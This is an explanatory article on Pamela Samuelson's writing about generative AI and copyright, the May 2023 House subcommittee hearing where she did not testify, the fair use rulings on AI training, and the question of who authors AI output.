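# Pamela Samuelson and the May 2023 House hearing on AI and copyright

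## Who testified in May 2023, and where Samuelson's views are recorded

Pamela Samuelson is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies copyright and has written about how it applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, music or code on request. She did not testify at the US House subcommittee hearing on AI and copyright on 17 May 2023, though some people believe she did. The printed record, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (House Judiciary Committee, 2023, Serial No. 118-20), lists five witnesses: Sy Damle, Chris Callison-Burch, Ashley Irwin, Dan Navarro and Jeffrey Sedlik. Nobody who spoke at the hearing mentioned Samuelson.

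### The hearing of 17 May 2023

The House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and the internet held the hearing under its chair, Darrell Issa of California. It lasted a little over two and a half hours.

Two of the witnesses, Damle and Callison-Burch, defended the use of copyrighted works to build AI systems. Damle, a former software engineer, had been general counsel of the US Copyright Office and was by then a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins. He told the subcommittee that he spoke for himself, not for the firm or its clients. Callison-Burch, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, was on sabbatical at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. He offered to explain the technology to people without a computer science degree, and disclosed that he had used ChatGPT to compose parts of his written testimony.

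The other three make their living from copyright. Irwin writes music for film and television and was president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists. The society has more than 3,000 members but cannot bargain for them as a union. *Statement of Ashley Irwin* (Irwin, 2023) attributes this to the federal labour board's 1984 decision that composers and lyricists were independent contractors. Navarro, a songwriter, singer and voice actor, testified as a supporter of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 100 arts organisations. Sedlik had worked as a photographer for 37 years and ran the PLUS Coalition, a non-profit building a global registry of visual works.

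No law professor sat on the panel. Academic writing on copyright reached the members mainly through Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, whose *Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Relationship to Copyright* (2023) recommended an article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey and another, then forthcoming, by Matthew Sag. He did not cite Samuelson, and neither did Irwin or Sedlik in their prepared statements. The printed record reproduces these statements as images, so a word search does not cover them. It remains unclear whether Damle or Navarro cited her in writing.

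Issa wanted a middle course between the restrictive rules he expected from Spain and Japan's apparent decision to free training from copyright altogether. *Issa Plans Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Office of Rep. Darrell Issa, 2023) had described the same aim five days earlier as a "delicate balance". Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether existing copyright law and recent Copyright Office guidance could deal with AI or whether Congress needed to legislate. Jerrold Nadler of New York, the senior Democrat on the full committee, asked how Congress could encourage the technology while protecting the creators whose works it depends on, and whether it should leave the matter to the courts for now.

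Issa also put several documents into the record, none of them by Samuelson: a guest column from *Billboard*, a position paper from the Copyright Alliance, his own statement, a summary and written answers from Stability AI (the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion), and two texts a chatbot wrote on request. One text argues that AI-generated material should be eligible for copyright, and the other argues that it should not.

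### The hearing of 16 May 2013

Samuelson did testify before this subcommittee ten years and a day before the May 2023 hearing. The House Judiciary Committee's *A Case Study for Consensus Building* (2013) lists her as the Richard M. Sherman Distinguished Professor of Law at Berkeley and faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. Her oral testimony begins on page 37 and her prepared statement on page 39.

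The subject was copyright reform. Samuelson and the other four witnesses had all taken part in the Copyright Principles Project, whose members held strong and often opposed views about copyright and had discussed them for three years. Bob Goodlatte, who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, explained the invitation in a statement that appears on the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Copyright Principles Project* page. He presented the five as an example of how people who disagree can debate productively, and added that the committee did not endorse the project's recommendations.

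The near-matching dates may explain why people place Samuelson at the later hearing. Both hearings also took place in room 2141 of the Rayburn House Office Building and had five witnesses, and Johnson, Nadler and Zoe Lofgren of California attended both. These similarities could have led someone to confuse the two, but no source shows how the mistake arose.

One member of the 2013 panel, Jon Baumgarten, did write to Issa and Johnson five days after the AI hearing. Baumgarten (2023), who had been general counsel of the Copyright Office from 1976 to 1979, disputed what Damle, who later held the same post, had told the subcommittee about fair use. He wrote solely on his own behalf, so the letter does not show what Samuelson thought.

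A search for testimony by Samuelson on AI before any congressional committee between 2023 and 2026 found none, though it found testimony by others. Sag (2023) was the copyright professor who testified when the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee took up AI and copyright on 12 July 2023. According to the House Judiciary Committee, Joshua Landau and Claire Laporte appeared before the House subcommittee on 10 April 2024. Maxwell Pritt, Michael Smith and Bhamati Viswanathan were among the witnesses at a July 2025 hearing on AI training, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute*. A complete witness list shows that Samuelson did not testify in May 2023. The evidence that she has not testified since is weaker because it rests on the search.

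### Where Samuelson wrote and spoke in 2023

Samuelson's views on AI and copyright are recorded in her publications and talks. *Legal Challenges to Generative AI, Part I* (Samuelson, 2023) is a four-page column on the subject in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a professional society for computer scientists. It appeared in July, two months after the hearing, so it cannot have shaped members' questions to the witnesses.

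In the same year, Samuelson published an article relevant to fair use in the journal *Science* and a review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent scholarship. She also gave an interview to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, and lectured on generative AI and copyright. This work was for scientists, lawyers and the general public, and no source shows that a member of the subcommittee requested or responded to it.

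On 30 August 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023) opened a study of the law and policy questions that AI raises, including training and output, and invited public comments. A search found no comment under Samuelson's name, but she may still have filed one, since scholars often comment jointly and a search can easily miss a co-signatory.

### Copyright, training and fair use

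Authors do not have to apply for copyright. It exists as soon as they put an original work into some lasting form, such as a manuscript, a recording or a computer file. It gives the owner exclusive rights. In *Jeff Sedlik Testifies in AI Hearing on APA’s Behalf*, Sedlik listed these for his own trade as the rights to reproduce, distribute, publicly display and adapt a work. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts or style. A biographer cannot stop others from repeating what she discovered about Lincoln, but she can object if they copy her chapters.

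Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its output, by running it over many examples. Callison-Burch described the procedure for language models. A program hides one or more consecutive words in a document, the model predicts them, and the program checks the prediction against the original. When the prediction is wrong, the program adjusts the parameters to make it more accurate. Over a very large number of documents, the model learns grammar, facts and the associations between words. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To train an image generator, the program adds noise to a picture and the model tries to restore it. Developers then often fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set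 of examples for a particular task.

Irwin objected to the word "training". He told the subcommittee that people train athletes and animals, and that he preferred to speak of "equipping" machines. Both he and Navarro also refused to call music "data", and IPWatchdog drew on that complaint for the headline of *Artists Tell House IP Subcommittee in AI Hearing* (2023). The choice of words has some legal significance. A developer who extracts patterns from a song seems to take only what copyright leaves free if the song is data, but has copied someone else's property if it is a work.

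Training requires copying because the developer must have the examples. Developers gather most of them with web crawlers, programs that visit pages and download them. Copyright covers nearly everything that people post online, including much of what the crawlers download. Some datasets also contain copyrighted books, gathered without the authors' consent. Callison-Burch said in 2023 that Google had trained its PaLM model on 780 billion words and that OpenAI had probably used about a trillion for GPT-4. Wikipedia, whose licence allows reuse, made up 0.19% of C4, a well-known training set drawn from the web.

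Damle did not dispute that copying takes place. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, asked him whether training a model on Taylor Swift's songs meant downloading them. Damle said that it did, and that the downloading was fair use. The parties therefore disagree about whether the law excuses the copying.

Fair use is the US rule that some unlicensed copying is lawful. It works as a defence: the person who copied raises it, and a court decides on the facts of the case. Courts weigh four factors, which Besek (2014) put into plain words in testimony to the House:

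- the purpose for which someone used the work;
- the type of work it is;
- how much of it the user took;
- how the new use could affect the actual or potential market for the work.

All four fair use factors bear on AI training. The first is the purpose of the use, and developers argue that theirs differs from a reader's or listener's because they copy works so that a model can learn from them. The second is the type of work, which matters because courts generally protect a novel or a photograph more strongly than a table of facts. The third is the amount copied. Developers ordinarily copy whole works, which would once have counted heavily against them, but Besek complained in 2014 that fair use had expanded so far that copying the full contents of millions of works could qualify. The fourth is the effect on the market. Sedlik testified that stock photo agencies already sold licences for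 AI training. If so, unlicensed training displaces sales that photographers could otherwise make, which is the kind of harm this factor covers.

One of the fair use factors concerns how important an extract is to the work it came from, not to whatever the copier builds. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, correctly told the hearing that even a small extract can be too much if it is the "heart" of the work. She then misapplied the factor by suggesting that creative works are the heart of AI. A legislator might cite AI systems' dependence on human work as a reason to make developers pay, but that dependence does not by itself count against developers under this factor.

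### Questions about training and questions about output

The output of a generative AI system, meaning what it produces for a user, may infringe the copyright in an existing work. The output itself may also be ineligible for copyright, because US law protects only what a human created. A court could find that a developer trained a model lawfully and still hold that a particular output infringes.

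Lieu put these questions to Damle using Taylor Swift as the example. Damle thought that training a model on her songs is fair use if the developer extracts only unprotected facts from them, but that a chatbot that printed her lyrics might go beyond fair use. He thought a new song in her style would not infringe, because anyone may use a style. A song that also imitated her voice would not infringe copyright either, in his view, but it might violate other laws. One of these is the right of publicity, a person's right, mostly under state law, to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. Lieu then asked whether he could register a copyright in the imitation. Damle doubted it, because the Copyright Office had said such works may not qualify for protection.

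Callison-Burch drew the same line with a comparison. A teenager who learns to sing from Taylor Swift's records does not infringe by listening, he said, and infringement becomes a question only when she releases an album. The comparison leaves out copying, since a developer has to copy the songs to train a model, while the teenager can hear them without copying anything. His written testimony also reports that in October 2021 he gave an earlier OpenAI model the first ten words of a Harry Potter novel, and it returned several pages of the book. He called such memorisation rare and attributed it to passages that occur many times in the training data. Developers can reduce it by removing duplicates. A publisher that sued over those pages could complain about both the output and the training, since the model could not have repeated the text if nobody had copied it into the training data.

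## Whether training on copyrighted works is fair use

In 2023 Samuelson thought that developers had a reasonable chance of defending training as fair use. She gave her reasons most fully in her *Science* article of 14 July. She also mentioned the May hearing there, describing it as Congress's first on generative AI and copyright. She wrote that the witnesses had expressed "divergent views", but did not name them or discuss what they had said.

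### Samuelson's 2023 writing on training

In an article in *Science*, Samuelson examined three lawsuits, focusing mostly on two against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, had filed one, and a group of visual artists had filed the other. The plaintiffs in both cases objected to the copying of images for training and claimed that the generator's outputs were infringing derivative works, meaning adaptations that only the copyright owner may authorise. In the third case, programmers challenged Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on billions of lines of open-source code, and Copilot, the coding assistant that uses it.

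Samuelson thought the complaints were wrong to allege that Stable Diffusion contains copies of the training images. The model instead contains parameters that represent concepts mathematically. She added that copyright in a photograph of a cat gives the photographer no rights over the features of cats. But she accepted that training requires at least temporary copies, so Stability AI would probably have to argue fair use.

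Her main precedent was *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 appeals court ruling. Google had scanned millions of library books to index them and show searchers short snippets. The court found this use "highly transformative", meaning that its purpose or character differed greatly from that of the books. Google had to copy whole books to index them, and Samuelson expected Stability AI to argue that it likewise had to copy whole images. She also cited *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court said in 2021 that courts should weigh the public benefits of a use against the copyright owner's lost revenue.

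Samuelson became more cautious partly because the Supreme Court narrowed the idea of transformative use in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, decided on 18 May 2023, the day after the hearing. A new meaning or message was no longer enough, and courts now had to look harder at whether the new use had a different purpose from the original and how commercial it was. She thought Stability AI could distinguish the case, because Warhol's print closely resembled Goldsmith's photograph and competed with it for the same magazine licences.

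The other consideration was whether the output infringed. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the games company Accolade had copied Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games. Accolade won, but Samuelson thought its defence would have faltered if it had copied the software to take Sega's expression. Stability AI's defence could fail in the same way if its generator produced infringing pictures.

Samuelson concluded that Stability AI "seemingly has a reasonable chance of prevailing", and that decisions might be years away. Much of the article sets out what each side would probably argue, so it is better read as a forecast than as an argument for developers. She warned that if the plaintiffs won, the only lawful generative AI systems in the United States might be those trained on public domain or licensed works. GPT-4 and Google's Bard could then be in jeopardy. Developers might also move to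 countries with looser rules, such as Israel, whose justice ministry had accepted training as fair use.

In her Jotwell review, published three days before the *Science* article, Samuelson discussed a paper on fair use by six Stanford researchers. She observed that some rulings favour computational uses of copyrighted works, while others suggest that "much will depend on the particular uses". The researchers recommended technical measures, such as filters that compare output with the training data, and she noted that these could strengthen a developer's fair use claim.

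Samuelson (2023), in *Generative AI Meets Copyright Law*, a lecture for a Berkeley computing course on 18 October, gave more space to the objections. One was that Google's copying had helped people find the authors' works, whereas Stable Diffusion lets users make pictures that compete with the artists' own. She thought courts might treat language models more leniently than image generators because language models abstract more from their sources. She also asked her students whether training on Books3, a collection of about 190,000 pirated books, would taint a fair use defence. She was not persuaded by the derivative-work claims, and called the copying of training data the issue "of greatest concern".

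### The argument for fair use, premise by premise

The argument for fair use is that training has a transformative purpose because it extracts patterns from works and not their expression. Under this argument, training also harms no market that copyright protects, because the resulting model seldom reproduces the works in its output.

Samuelson, Damle and Callison-Burch all accepted the premise about patterns. Sag (2023) also accepted it in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* and illustrated it with the phrase "the girl with the dark". A model learns from repeated exposure, not from any one book, that "hair" is a likely next word and "propeller" is an unlikely one. Sag classed such training as non-expressive use, which means copying a work without conveying its expression to a new audience. Courts had already excused this kind of copying for search engines, plagiarism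 detectors and software reverse engineering.

Sedlik objected that the copying is itself an infringement, whether or not the output resembles the source, because reproduction is a separate right. But he also told Lofgren that the copying infringes unless fair use excuses it, so this objection shows only that developers need a defence. His other objection, which is harder to answer, was that a photograph is the photographer's own depiction of facts and not merely a set of unprotected facts. An image generator needs to learn how pictures look as well as what they show, so the premise holds only if what it learns is general enough to count as style or technique.

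In discussing the purpose of the use, Damle relied on the Google Books ruling and a longer history of fair use cases. He said the Supreme Court had applied fair use to home video recording in 1984 and later to software interfaces, while courts had refused it to Napster, the music-sharing service. Callison-Burch thought training was "squarely" within fair use. Samuelson also treated Google Books as a strong precedent, but unlike them, she had to address *Warhol*.

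The purpose of the copying also bears on Ross's argument about the "heart" of a work, because courts judge the amount copied partly by that purpose. They can excuse copying a whole work when the purpose requires it, as they did for Google. Copying the heart of a work counts most against fair use when that part reaches an audience. Sag gave the example of Meltwater, a media-monitoring company that lost a fair use case because the news extracts it sent to subscribers were too long and too close to the heart of the articles. Training a model on the same articles would be easier to defend if the model did not repeat them.

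Issa disputed the comparison between training and human learning. According to the House Judiciary Committee's record, he said that a student's course materials are typically paid for once, and the student may then use what they taught. Damle called the analogy close and said machines need billions of works because they learn less efficiently than people. Issa replied that being a bad student is no reason not to pay. Damle said that payment was a different question, while Callison-Burch agreed that it matters where developers get their material. Irwin added that musicians' inspiration had been paid for at every step, through radio royalties, records and sheet music.

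This objection concerns access more than training. Sag said that copyright owners can charge for access to their works, but not for non-expressive use as such. A developer who trains on free web pages can answer Issa that students also read these without paying, but one who downloads pirated books has a much weaker answer. Sag warned that courts might count unlawful access against commercial developers, and cited a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had used "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated books.

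The premise about output had wide support, but mostly with conditions. Samuelson noted that the artists suing Stability AI had conceded that its images were unlikely to closely match any particular training image. In her October lecture she cited a study in which 1% of Copilot's outputs matched its training code, and asked whether that was enough to make Copilot an infringer. Famous characters are a particular difficulty because they appear in so many training images. Sag called this the "Snoopy problem". He wrote that the argument from non-expressive use no longer applies if ordinary and foreseeable use of a model produces infringing content. He saw no obvious fair use argument to replace it, except perhaps for non-commercial research.

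The premise about markets is the weakest. Stock agencies already sold training licences, and Sedlik told the subcommittee that he had offered his own photographs for AI training for years. Callison-Burch defended fair use but thought companies might well license images and songs voluntarily. Samuelson conceded that Getty's licensing business strengthened its case. She thought the artists' case was weaker because Stability AI could not have bought a licence from everyone in their class.

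But a licensing market cannot settle by itself whether training is fair use, because the argument from lost fees is partly circular. A missing fee is a legal harm only if the owner was entitled to charge it, which depends on whether the use was fair. Samuelson raised a related difficulty, using the example of Reddit, which had announced that developers would need a licence to train on its users' posts. If a new market like this made unlicensed training unfair, early developers would have trained for free and later ones would have to pay.

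Irwin made a different market argument, telling the subcommittee that AI-generated music would dilute the market for human work. He concluded that such output should not receive copyright. He did not connect market dilution to fair use, but a federal judge did two years later.

### Lieu's Taylor Swift example

Lieu applied the same argument to one set of works when he asked Damle about Taylor Swift's songs. He imagined a developer building a commercial music application without her permission.

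When Damle called the downloading fair use, Lieu asked why YouTube pays Swift for her songs. Damle answered that YouTube streams her songs to listeners, which is a public performance. The training program does not play them to anyone. The concept of non-expressive use rests on this distinction. Baumgarten disputed Damle's reading of the law. Neither Lieu nor Damle said where the songs came from, and a pirate site would be a worse source than a lawful one.

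Damle's answer on training depended partly on how the developer had built the model. Fair use is also harder to establish for songs than for the old library books that Google scanned. In her October lecture, Samuelson explained that highly expressive works typically get broader protection and leave less room for fair use. She also said that owners of music and visual art objected most strongly to generative AI.

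Damle's doubts about an application that prints Swift's lyrics concerned its output, but such output could also affect whether the training was fair use. By Sag's account, the non-expressive use argument would not protect a model that regularly returned lyrics in ordinary use. Samuelson thought a court might find the training copies infringing if the outputs infringed.

Lieu described a new song with lyrics "similar to" Swift's, and Damle treated the similarity as a matter of style. Samuelson agreed with him about style, but she noted in *Science* that a work can infringe if its expression closely resembles that of a particular earlier work. Although a song about heartbreak in Swift's manner is lawful, Damle did not address the possibility that the new song might infringe by closely following the words of a specific Swift song.

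Imitating Swift's voice mainly raises questions about the right of publicity, which Callison-Burch suggested Congress consider. Sag told the Senate that the country needed a national law on that right. He considered such a law more pressing than any change to copyright.

### Court rulings and the Copyright Office's report

Since 2023, courts have mostly accepted that training a generative AI model can be transformative. They have disagreed about market harm, and one court treated pirated copies as a separate wrong.

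*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* came first, though it did not involve generative AI. Ross trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions in its Westlaw database. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, reported that Judge Stephanos Bibas at first declined to decide fair use without a trial. In February 2025 he changed course and rejected the fair use defence of Ross, which was bankrupt by then.

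The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes the dispute as the first appeal over AI training and fair use, and as one about a competing research platform. Ross lost even though its tool gave users court decisions and did not reproduce the protected headnotes. It is therefore risky to base a fair use argument mainly on the absence of protected text in a tool's output.

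How far the ruling reaches is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, presented it as a general rule that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, also thought the ruling threatened developers, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Mills's version is probably too broad. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, although lawyers expected litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

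Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use. But he held that fair use did not excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a central library. His ruling comes close to the answer that Issa's question invited, which is that a developer may train models on books without paying for that use but may not build its library from pirated copies. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills reported that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review the fair use ruling.

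In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria also found training on books transformative and ruled for Meta, but his reasoning was less favorable to developers. He rejected any rule that a transformative purpose automatically protects the copier. He thought the plaintiffs might have shown market dilution, which happens when many AI-generated works reduce sales of human ones without copying any of them. Winters and Mechling (2025) explained in *From Input to Impact* that any "meaningful evidence" of dilution would have saved the plaintiffs from defeat at this stage, but they had offered none. The theory turns the fear Irwin had expressed into a legal argument. It also departs from Samuelson's reading of *Sega*, where the court regarded competition from non-infringing works as the kind that copyright should encourage.

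Sedlik's argument about training licences failed in both California cases. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* reports that both judges held that authors cannot defeat fair use by pointing to lost fees for training. If Mills is right that the Third Circuit gave weight to licensing markets, its reasoning conflicts with that of the California judges. The Third Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts only within its region, which does not include California or New York.

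The Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on training in May 2025, before the California rulings. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the report concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not. The Office also endorsed market dilution as a form of harm. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, criticises this theory as new and untested, since it would count competition from non-infringing works as harm simply because they belong to the same genre. Courts may consider the Office's reasoning but do not have to follow it.

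Samuelson discussed *Bartz* and *Kadrey* in September 2025 on a Lawfare podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Samuelson, 2025), and again in November in a column for *Communications of the ACM*, *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe*. The column repeats her 2023 point that courts regard transformative uses as less likely to displace demand for the original. *Kadrey* weakens that connection, since Chhabria found the use transformative and still thought it could seriously harm the market. Samuelson also reviewed the rulings on training in *Generative AI* (Samuelson, 2025), her keynote at a Colorado conference in November, and compared generative AI with earlier disruptions such as photocopying and home taping.

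All three predate the Third Circuit's decision, so they cannot show what she thinks of it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for treating the headnotes as copyrightable and argued that the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection where there are very few ways to express an idea. Samuelson co-founded Authors Alliance, but its statement is not evidence of her view.

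The next major test is in New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and the defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule in their favour without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief opposing the defendants in October, arguing that *Warhol* undermines the older fair use decisions and that Google Books, *Google v. Oracle* and the reverse-engineering cases do not apply to AI training. Those are largely the precedents Samuelson relied on in 2023. Stein must follow the Google Books ruling if he finds it applicable, because it came from the appeals court above his own. Williams (2026) reported on 5 November that US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

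## Who is the author of what an AI system produces

In 2020 Samuelson argued that if anyone should own the copyright in an AI system's output, it is the person who used the system to produce it. US courts have since held that a machine cannot be an author. The Copyright Office goes further and refuses to protect output that a user obtained only by writing prompts (instructions to the system). An artist is challenging that position in court.

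### Samuelson's case for the user

Samuelson has written about this question since at least 1986, when she published *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* in the University of Pittsburgh's law review. *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (Grimmelmann, 2016) lists the article with other early studies, most of which concluded that computers are not authors. Samuelson explained her answer to computer scientists in *AI Authorship?*, a July 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. She wrote that she had argued for it elsewhere, probably meaning the 1986 article.

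Congress had twice asked for advice on the matter. In 1979 a commission it had created found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes authorship, and compared computers to cameras. In the 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment studied the question but gave no answer. Samuelson suggested that this was because the question was still a "toy problem", since no program had yet produced anything of commercial value. She changed her mind about the question's importance after seeing *The Next Rembrandt*, a convincing portrait that a team of art experts and computer scientists had generated from models of Rembrandt's paintings.

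By 2020 commentators had proposed almost every possible owner. Some favoured the firm that wrote the program, some the user, and some both together. Others wanted to adapt the work-for-hire rules, under which the law treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates, and still others thought that nobody should own the output. A trial judge had ruled that way on photographs that a macaque took of itself with a photographer's camera. The machine was unlikely to qualify in the United States because the Copyright Office required a human creator.

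Two rulings that Samuelson described weaken the programmer's claim to authorship. In 2017 an appeals court held that drawings made with a design program did not infringe the program's copyright, because to infringe they would have had to contain some of the program's expression. In 2018 a court rejected a similar claim over Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, reasoning that most of the film's creative expression came from Disney, not the effects software. Samuelson also pointed out that the training data, models and software in an AI system may come from different suppliers, so there may be no single programmer to reward.

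Samuelson preferred the user for practical reasons. The user has already paid for the software, has the output, has discovered that it may be worth something, and is usually in the best position to sell it. She thought that if anyone needs the incentive of copyright, it is the person who turns raw output into something marketable.

Users often edit the output too, and Samuelson had precedents for such cases. In 1927 a British court treated a medium named Cummins as the author of a text supposedly received from the spirit world, because Cummins had "translated" it into English. In 2000 a US court upheld the copyright in *A Course in Miracles* because people had creatively selected and arranged the material, although the first registration application had named Jesus as the author. A Chinese court took a similar approach to an AI-generated report, protecting only what the claimant had changed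 or added. Another Chinese court, however, protected an automatically generated article about the stock market.

Most of Samuelson's reasons are about who could make good use of a copyright, and they do not show that the user created the output. The argument from editing is about creation, but it supports protection only for the user's own changes.

Samuelson (2025) returned to the subject in *AI Authorship Revisited*, another column for the same magazine, published in July. Most of it describes the Copyright Office's policy, but she also assessed the theory of "authorship by adoption", which holds that users become authors by choosing which outputs to adopt as their own. Its supporters rely on a mid-twentieth-century ruling, *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, which suggested that an artist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result. Samuelson thought this inconsistent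 with the Supreme Court's later decision in *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, which requires human creativity. She added that a person who finds a beautiful rock cannot claim copyright in its shape.

The rock example is in tension with her 2020 point that the user discovers the output's value. The two columns are compatible if the earlier one explains only who should own a copyright once the law grants one. In 2025, Samuelson neither repeated nor withdrew her preference for the user.

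### From a single prompt to a photograph

The human authorship requirement limits copyright to human creations. The Copyright Act does not state it expressly. The Copyright Office derives it from more than a century of rulings in which courts looked for an author's intellectual contribution, and from *Feist*, which made originality a constitutional condition of copyright. In practice, the Office asks which parts of a work were created by a person and which by the machine.

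At the May 2023 hearing, Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, cited *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, according to the House Judiciary Committee's record. In that 1884 case, the Supreme Court held that a photograph can qualify for copyright if the photographer makes creative decisions about it. Fitzgerald noted that the Copyright Office did not accept the comparison between photography and generative AI. The Office compared the user to a client who hires an artist.

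He then asked Damle whether the Office had decided correctly on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Office had registered the whole book, then cancelled the registration after a staff member saw Kashtanova's social media post about it. A new certificate covered the story and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the images, but not the images themselves. Damle thought the Office was right about a user who supplies only a simple prompt. He called that an extreme example and expected most users to contribute much more.

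Authorship is harder to determine when a user prompts a system repeatedly. Damle told Fitzgerald that the result should be copyrightable "to some degree" when the user and the system go back and forth and the user exercises some control. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) took a stricter view in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*. According to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the Office concluded that however often a user revises a prompt, the final output reflects "the user’s acceptance of the AI system’s interpretation". On this view, a user who selects an image after a hundred attempts is still not the author of what it shows.

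The Office's main reason was that users lack control. The same prompt can produce different outputs at different times, and nobody can predict exactly how a prompt will affect a model with billions of parameters. A long, inventive prompt may qualify for copyright as writing, but that copyright does not extend to the resulting picture. The Office also cited cases in which courts rejected co-authorship claims by people who had given someone else detailed instructions. Samuelson wrote in *AI Authorship Revisited* that these cases support the Office's position on prompts.

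People disagree much less about an AI-generated image that a person then edits by hand. Damle used this as an example of sufficient human authorship, the Office accepts that creative changes can qualify, and Samuelson had made a similar point about editing in 2020. The copyright covers only the changes, so others are free to use the underlying output.

Damle also described the reverse case, in which a user starts with an image and asks the system to alter it. Kashtanova later tested this by giving Midjourney a black-and-white drawing of part of a woman's face with roses coming out of her head. Midjourney added realistic features and red flowers. The Office held that Kashtanova's copyright covers only the expressive parts of the drawing still visible in the result.

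A photograph is at the other end of the scale, although a machine records it. Damle said that photographers control the picture through settings and framing, and that some users of generative AI have comparable control. Sedlik called this a "false equivalency". He told the subcommittee that photographers decide what to include, where to place it, how to guide the viewer's eye with light and focus, and when to take the picture. In his view, typing a text prompt involves nothing equivalent.

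Both men based their arguments on control and differed mainly over how much of it a prompt gives. Sedlik's argument is more convincing for a short prompt, which leaves nearly all the creative decisions to the model. Unpredictability alone does not rule out authorship, because a street photographer does not control the passers-by either. But the photographer decides how the camera will show them, whereas someone who only writes prompts can request a composition and then accept or reject the result.

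### The other exchanges at the hearing

Callison-Burch called the Copyright Office's guidance "ill-advised". He described it as denying copyright to works that involve substantive use of generative AI, and argued that people who collaborate with AI deserve the copyright in the result. His description was too broad, because the guidance, as Nadler had explained earlier in the hearing, calls for case-by-case decisions and can protect only parts of a work. Callison-Burch and Samuelson both favoured the user, but he thought the user had earned the copyright by collaborating, while she relied more on who could put the work to use.

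The three witnesses from the arts wanted copyright to remain limited to human work. Sedlik said that images a machine produces in response to prompts should stay ineligible. Navarro argued that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and that "machines don’t need incentives". Samuelson's 2020 column partly answers Navarro, since the incentive she had in mind was for the user who prepares the output for sale. This answer is strongest when the user has real work to do, because someone who can publish the first result within seconds needs little encouragement.

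In his written statement, Irwin asked Congress to amend the Copyright Act if courts ever extended protection to AI authorship. He took this proposal from the Authors Guild, which later told the Copyright Office that AI output competes unfairly with human authors' work. The Office recognised the concern but considered the effect on authors' employment uncertain.

Irwin did not object to every use of AI. He told Johnson that he had used AI tools to compose for almost 30 years, often starting with music he had written and always deciding what went into the final piece. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* lists assistive uses that the Office discussed, such as sharpening a picture or suggesting ideas for a song. These uses do not affect the copyright in what the human then creates.

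Denying copyright to AI output, a rule the artists supported, may also help developers by giving them a free supply of training text. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, asked about training on synthetic data, meaning data that an AI system has generated. Callison-Burch replied that a developer could in theory have a model write a trillion words, which would carry no copyright, and train a new model on those alone. However, the first model would still have been trained on human writing, and some of its output might infringe copyright.

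Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, compared the authorship question to the legal test for whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, which depends on how much control the company exercises. Damle found the comparison useful and said copyright lawyers were already drawing on work-for-hire law in this way.

Control fits the Office's approach well as a test of how much the user contributed, but using it to decide ownership goes much further, because an employer can own a work without having created any of it. Samuelson listed the work-for-hire proposal in 2020 but did not adopt it. Her own answer leads to a similar owner, but her reasons did not include how closely the user had directed the machine.

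Issa ended the hearing by raising the worry that someone might use computers to generate hundreds of trillions of songs or pictures and then accuse anyone who later made something similar of copying. He wanted to prevent this and invited the witnesses to send him their views.

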